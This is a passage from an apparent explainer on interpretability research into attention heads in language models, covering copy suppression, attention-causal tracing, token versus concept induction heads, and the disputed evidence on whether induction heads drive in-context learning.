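They first tested the second and third steps on the weights. To test the third, they computed the head's output if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To test the second, they built a query from the direction that represents a prediction of each token, and compared it with keys for every token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best match was the key of the predicted token. The match was much worse when they built the query from the representation of the current token instead, so the head does not just attend to repeats of the current token.

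They then designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except these steps. The first part splits the head's output by attended position and keeps only the component that lowers the logit of the token at that position. The second part keeps the contributions from only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly just before the head acts, and replaces each of the others with its mean. In the example, the ablated head can still lower the logit of "love" but do almost nothing else.

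The score is

effect explained = 1 − D(preserving ablation) / D(mean ablation),

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. On ordinary web text, the results were:

| What the ablation preserves | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only lowering the logit of the attended token | 81.1% |
| Only attention to strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
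| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |

In the ablation, the three steps explained a larger share of the head's effect, 88.1 per cent, in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

This is much stronger evidence than showing that the head suppresses names in one kind of sentence. The test covers ordinary text, and KL divergence counts changes to every token's probability, so improvements in one place cannot cancel damage in another. But the 76.9 per cent corresponds to a less complete match in the logits, because for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the ablation leaves 23 per cent of the divergence, the missing change in the logits is about 48 per cent (√0.23) as large as the change from removing the head.

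The test also constrains the head's output more than its attention. The ablation keeps the head's own attention weights for the tokens that pass the 5 per cent filter, so it does not test whether the claimed rule could produce those weights. McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter version that kept only the part of the query that represents predictions of tokens in the text, and it explained less. They acknowledge that they cannot explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. On sentences with two names, the head also responds to information in the name movers' output other than the predicted name.

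Copy suppression may explain the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues found in large models. McDougall and colleagues tested heads in several models on repeated random tokens and on sentences with two names, and found that heads that push down the induction target also tend to suppress names. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first on both measures. A researcher who saw it only on repeated random tokens might call it an anti-induction head that finds matches and suppresses what followed them. The more general explanation is that other heads do the induction and head 10.7 suppresses whatever they predict. Removing the induction heads would help distinguish the two explanations. An anti-induction head should still attend to the target, while a copy-suppression head should mostly stop.

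There is a similar ambiguity in heads that favour a true answer over a false one in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) found that strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, which indicates that they suppress copied tokens in general.

### Finding what causes a head to attend

All these tests start with a hypothesis. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead start with one case in which a head attends from one token to another and look for what caused it. They search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace of the residual stream, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

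The softmax makes this hard, because each attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions. Franco and Crovella replace it with a simpler quantity, relative attention, which is the score of the attended position minus the average score of the others:

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − average of sᵢₘ over all other positions m.

Unlike the attention weight, this is linear in the scores, so they can divide it among its causes. They first use the singular value decomposition, which writes the head's query-key matrix as a sum of simple terms:

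W_Qᵀ W_K = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each term compares one direction at the current position, uₖ, with one direction at the earlier position, vₖ, and σₖ is the strength of the comparison. The analysis keeps the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total relative attention. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the analysis can then calculate how much each component contributed through those terms, and again keep the smallest sufficient set of components.

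For the induction head in the cat sentence, the method should find the embedding of the second "cat" on the query side and the previous-token head's output at "sat" on the key side. In the position-copying version of induction, it should instead find a head that copied the position of the first "cat". The two versions have identical attention patterns, so this method is one of the few ways to tell them apart without proposing each path in advance.

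Franco and Crovella found that a small number of terms was consistently enough. Removing these signals changed the model's performance, even though the residual stream pointed in almost the same direction before and after the change, as measured by cosine similarity. The method needs only one run of the model on one prompt, without a second text or patching. They also used it to find signals that make heads attend to the attention sink, in both GPT-2 and the newer Gemma-2 2B.

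Relative attention is an imperfect substitute for the softmax. In an earlier example, the induction target had a score of 5, the start token 4 and seven other positions 0. The target got 0.71 of the attention and had a relative attention of 5 − 4/8 = 4.5. If the start token's score rises to 6, the target's share falls to 0.27, but its relative attention falls only to 4.25. The method can therefore explain why a head scores a position highly without explaining why another position gets most of the attention. For heads with strong sinks, the sink is worth tracing as well as the target.

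*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and reports circuits with much less noise, whose signals can often be described briefly in ordinary language. Such a description should cover both the query and the key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into small components, found a query component that is strongly active on forms of the verb "to be", such as "is" and "were". On some of these words, the component had no effect on the model's output, because it can influence attention only if a matching key component is active at an earlier position. Likewise, evidence for a match in an induction head should include both "cat" in the query and a key that carries the mark of "cat". The experimenter can test the pair by removing each signal separately and checking that the head stops attending to "sat"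 both times.

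## From test sequences to ordinary text

Much of the evidence about induction heads comes from repeated random tokens, which almost never occur in real text. Once a head has passed on such sequences, people often go on to assume that:

1. the head also does induction on ordinary text;
2. induction is all the head does;
3. some broad ability of the model, such as learning a new task from examples in the prompt, depends on the head.

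Passing a test on random tokens doesn't establish any of these assumptions. Two studies of the third assumption seem to contradict each other, largely because they tested different things.

### Induction on ordinary text

Ordinary text gives an induction head many opportunities to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models on 41.7 billion tokens and found that 31.7 per cent of those tokens were the second token of a pair that had already occurred in the same context window. A model could have predicted all of these by copying.

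Many of the tokens that induction predicts correctly in ordinary text would be easy to predict anyway, because pairs like "of the" recur in any long text. A head's behaviour is more informative where induction gives the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. As induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it assigned more probability to "Dursley". In a trained model, ablating an induction head should therefore improve the prediction of "Potter" and harm predictions where the text does repeat. Ablating a head that supports prediction in general should harm both.

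A head's score on random tokens can also be a poor predictor of its behaviour on other input. Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction by penalising attention to induction targets during training. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model still attended to induction targets in natural language and copied from them. When they computed it on the training text instead, this attention decreased on both kinds of input. However, the model still learned to copy random sequences by attending one position beyond the usual target. In BOS k q m t z k q m, such a head would attend to z instead of t, presumably because a previous-token head had copied information about t to that position. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so differences this large between random and natural text are less likely in ordinary models.

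Ablation studies also often rely on artificial input. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on synthetic sequences to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. For natural language, the paper examines one simple sentence pattern in one model. The pattern is a good test case because it involves tokens such as "the" or "New", which can be followed by different tokens within a single text, but testing it can't show how often the heads do induction in practice.

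The experimenter can take a larger sample of ordinary text and measure the effect of ablating the head separately at positions where copying gives the right next token, where it gives the wrong one, and where the current token has not occurred before.

### Heads that do more than copy tokens

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. All three copy random sequences, but two of them also do something more abstract:

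| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the paper's text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

To study the translation head, Olsson and colleagues gave the model a sentence in English, French and German. The head attended to the word in an earlier version that came next in meaning, even where the word order differed. It did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and they suspect that later layers process its output further.

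The test sequences for the pattern-matching head contained lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier numbers in the right category. Spreading attention evenly over all the earlier numbers would put about 25 per cent there, and matching only one of the two words would put about 50 per cent there. The head must therefore use both words at least some of the time.

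These examples refute the assumption that a head which copies random tokens does nothing else. They don't show that such heads are common, because Olsson and colleagues selected the examples as illustrations. Nor do they show that the model needs the heads for translation or pattern matching, because Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations in this model.

A head like this may still have only one function, which is to find a similar context and promote whatever followed it. On random tokens, this would produce exact copying. The claim "it copies repeated tokens" would then be too narrow, just as "it suppresses names" was too narrow for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues also consider that the head may copy exact tokens when it reads them directly and match abstract categories when it reads the output of earlier layers.

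Other heads have functions that are harder to unite under one description. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The results suggest that head 10.2 in GPT-2 small has several functions. Ablating it had a large effect on both copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses, compared with ablating other heads in its layer. It is also one of the backup name movers described earlier.

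A head that performs several functions can fail a test of target specificity even when the claim about it is correct. Suppose an experimenter claims that head 10.2 copies digits, and chooses web addresses as the control task. If ablating the head harms performance on both tasks, the result refutes the claim that the head copies only digits, but not the claim that it copies digits.

The same paper also found a difference between the two induction heads in layer 5. The features most strongly linked to head 5.1 respond when at least two tokens match, while head 5.5 mainly handles shorter matches. Tests on synthetic sequences support this. Head 5.1's induction score rose sharply as the match got longer, while head 5.5's was already high for short matches.

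### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Feucht and colleagues call the heads that copy single tokens token induction heads and those that copy whole words concept induction heads. In the four models they studied, the highest-scoring heads of the two kinds overlapped little, and the two scores were not correlated.

In the list-copying experiment described earlier, they also ablated the concept heads and tested translation, synonyms and antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

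| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | unaffected | accuracy falls |

After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 of the model's 1,024 heads, all of them token heads, it began to paraphrase text it was supposed to copy. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a list comprehension. They chose 32 because ablating that many heads produced this effect without stopping the models from copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

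The same heads can therefore be essential for copying random tokens but unnecessary for conveying the meaning of an English sentence. A search based on prefix matching would also miss most concept heads, since even the high-scoring ones in Llama-2-7b had prefix-matching scores of at most about 0.20.

The division between token heads and concept heads is not perfect. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranks third for copying tokens but also attends to the ends of words. When every word was a single token, ablating concept heads still hurt translation more than copying, but by a smaller margin. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads gave less clear results.

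### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning means using the text of a prompt to make better predictions without changing the model's weights. Researchers measure it by accuracy on few-shot tasks or by the token-loss difference, which is the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including those that match similar tokens, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, which they defined as the token-loss difference. They considered their evidence strong for small attention-only models, where they could ablate heads. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. More than 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference appeared during the same short phase of training as the induction heads. But models might also learn other ways to combine heads across layers during this phase, which could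 account for some of the improvement.

Crosbie and Shutova tested the few-shot version of the claim by ablation. In one task, Llama-3-8B saw ten examples of four-letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. It then labelled a new sequence correctly 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Intervention on 1 per cent of heads (about ten) | Accuracy |
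|---|---|
| Replace the top induction heads with their means | 59.7% |
| Block only the induction attention of those heads | 65.3% |
| Replace random heads in the same layers with their means | 85.9% |

The paper's widely quoted figure of "up to ~32%" comes from the first row, where accuracy fell by 31.6 percentage points. The same ablation in InternLM2-20B lowered accuracy from 88.1 to 73.4 per cent. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gained from examples on ordinary classification tasks. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1 per cent of induction heads removed 63.8 per cent of this gain on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. On nearly all of these tasks, the ablation harmed performance more with examples than without them, so it did not just damage the model in general.

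The blocking experiment is weaker evidence for induction than it seems. It blocked the selected heads' attention from the final colon to all earlier labels, right or wrong. The drop in accuracy shows that the model relies on these heads attending to the labels, but accuracy would also have dropped if the heads used the labels for something other than copying.

### The rival explanation from function vectors

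In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. When a prompt contains examples of a task, function-vector heads write a summary of the task, called a function vector. For example, inserting the function vector for antonyms while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it produce antonyms.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its mean over correct prompts and measured how much this favoured the right answer.

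Seven of the 12 models had no head in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors. In the others, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that matter because of their function vectors.

To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

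| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Tasks | letter and word patterns, text classification | 19 language tasks |
| Answers | a choice between two or four labels | the correct output for each task, often a word that is not in the prompt |
| Heads ablated | top 1% and 3% by prefix matching | top 1% to 20% by induction score, with and without sparing function-vector heads |
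| Replacement | mean over ordinary prose | mean over task prompts |
| Controls | random heads from the same layers | random heads from the whole model |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Before excluding any heads from the ablation, Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. The studies disagree about which property of those heads was responsible.

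### Which differences matter

Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less relative to function-vector heads as models get larger. Crosbie and Shutova used larger models, so they should have found smaller effects if this trend held.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. When the answer is "Foo" or "Bar", a head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt's collection includes translating words and naming capitals, where exact copying usually fails because the answer is not in the prompt. It also includes tasks that allow copying, such as choosing the first item in a list, so an average over all the tasks could hide a large effect on a few of them.

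The choice of which heads to spare also matters. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and evaluation, but in the same format. By sparing the top function-vector heads, they kept the heads already known to affect this kind of task most, so it is less surprising that the remaining induction heads had little effect.

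Leaving a head out of the ablation because it handles both induction and function vectors also leaves open which of the two mattered. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the head's effect to function vectors. Ablating function-vector heads that do little induction harms performance, which supports their view, but the induction done by the spared heads could still be useful.

The replacement values could account for part of the difference. A mean over task prompts keeps whatever the head writes in all of them, while a mean over prose does not, so the task mean should usually do less damage. However, Yin and Steinhardt report similar findings with zero ablation, which keeps none of the head's output.

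Their controls may also have made induction heads look less important. They chose random heads from the whole model, including some in the earliest layers, where ablation can be especially harmful. However, they also ablated random heads in particular layers as a separate check.

A direct test would repeat the Foo and Bar experiment while sparing function-vector heads, then do the same with tasks whose answers never appear in the prompt. If the damage persists only for Foo and Bar, the type of task explains most of the conflict. If it disappears for both kinds of task, Yin and Steinhardt's account is more likely to be right, though the spared heads could still be contributing through induction.

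Function-vector heads don't all do the same thing either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers", and the cancellers play a suppressive role. Ablating both groups together measures only their net effect, so it could understate how much each contributes.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models.

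*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same reversal in three more models and gives a clue to its cause. Early in the text, after the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads, but this damage soon levelled off. The damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position, as expected if longer texts offer more to copy.

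The token-loss difference, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, hides damage that is equal at both positions. If ablating function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.20 at both tokens, the difference does not change. If ablating induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.20. Only the induction heads would then look important, although both ablations raised the loss at the 500th token by similar amounts.

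The paper also shows that the balance depends on the model. Two of its models had unusual designs. One was grown by adding layers during training, and the other reuses its layers. When a large share of heads was ablated, few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference both depended more on induction heads in these two models than in the standard model.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

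Ablation can show what a trained model depends on, but not whether the ability could have developed without induction heads. Şahin and colleagues investigated this with a training method called Hapax, named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax ignores the model's errors on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the model still reads the second "cat" and the second "sat", but is not trained to predict them.

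After 5,000 training steps, a billion-parameter model trained this way, the Hapax model, completed repeated random sequences 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens during training left accuracy at 93.5 per cent, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that it had developed some copying ability later.

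The effect on few-shot learning depended on whether copying could produce the answer. The table gives accuracy with five examples:

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Classify sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Four word tasks, such as plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Translate words from eight languages | 4.3% | 6.1% |
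| Average of 34 "abstractive" tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Şahin and colleagues call a task abstractive if its answer does not appear in the model's input. Their 34 tasks include sentiment classification, even though its labels usually appear in the examples. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The Hapax model then averaged 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. The Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

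This second version favours a model that copies less. There are only two sentiment labels, so removing examples with the right label leaves five examples that all have the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent, probably because it copied that label, while the Hapax model's rose to 36.8 per cent. The word and translation tasks are a fairer comparison. Their answers rarely appear in the examples, so the two versions gave almost identical results, and the Hapax model did better than the ordinary one in both.

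These results fit both ablation studies. Suppressing copying hurt performance badly when the model could copy a label or an item from the prompt, as in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, but only a little when it had to produce a word that wasn't in the prompt. Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model, and its few-shot performance on abstractive tasks depended on them.

The experiment also supports the distinction between the two measures of in-context learning. During training, the token-loss difference improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that could not be predicted by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

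Despite the Hapax results, an ordinary model may still use induction heads on abstractive tasks, because two models can learn the same task differently. Hapax also weakened induction without eliminating it. A stricter version, which ignored similar tokens as well as identical ones, reduced copying further but lowered the average on the 34 tasks to 10.9 per cent. That version ignored 52.5 per cent of the training tokens, so it probably also removed useful training unrelated to copying. The main results come from one training run per method, although two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

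### State the inputs, the metric and the scope

A claim about a head or group of heads should specify the inputs used to test it, the metric that changed, and the models, heads and tasks it covers. The choice of heads needs particular care because "the top induction heads" can mean the top 1 per cent in the whole model or, as in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, the top 2 per cent in each layer, which may include heads from layers where no head does induction.

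| Broad claim | What the experiment supports |
|---|---|
| Induction heads drive in-context learning. | In Llama-3-8B, replacing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered ten-shot accuracy on repeated letter patterns from 91.3% to 59.7%. |
| Induction heads hardly matter for in-context learning. | In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads outside the top 2% for function vectors lowered average accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as much as ablating random heads. |
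| In-context learning can develop without induction heads. | A model with a billion parameters and weakened induction nearly matched an ordinary model's average on 34 abstractive tasks, but did much worse on most tasks that require copying from the prompt. |

The broad claims contradict one another, but all three of the narrower ones can be true.
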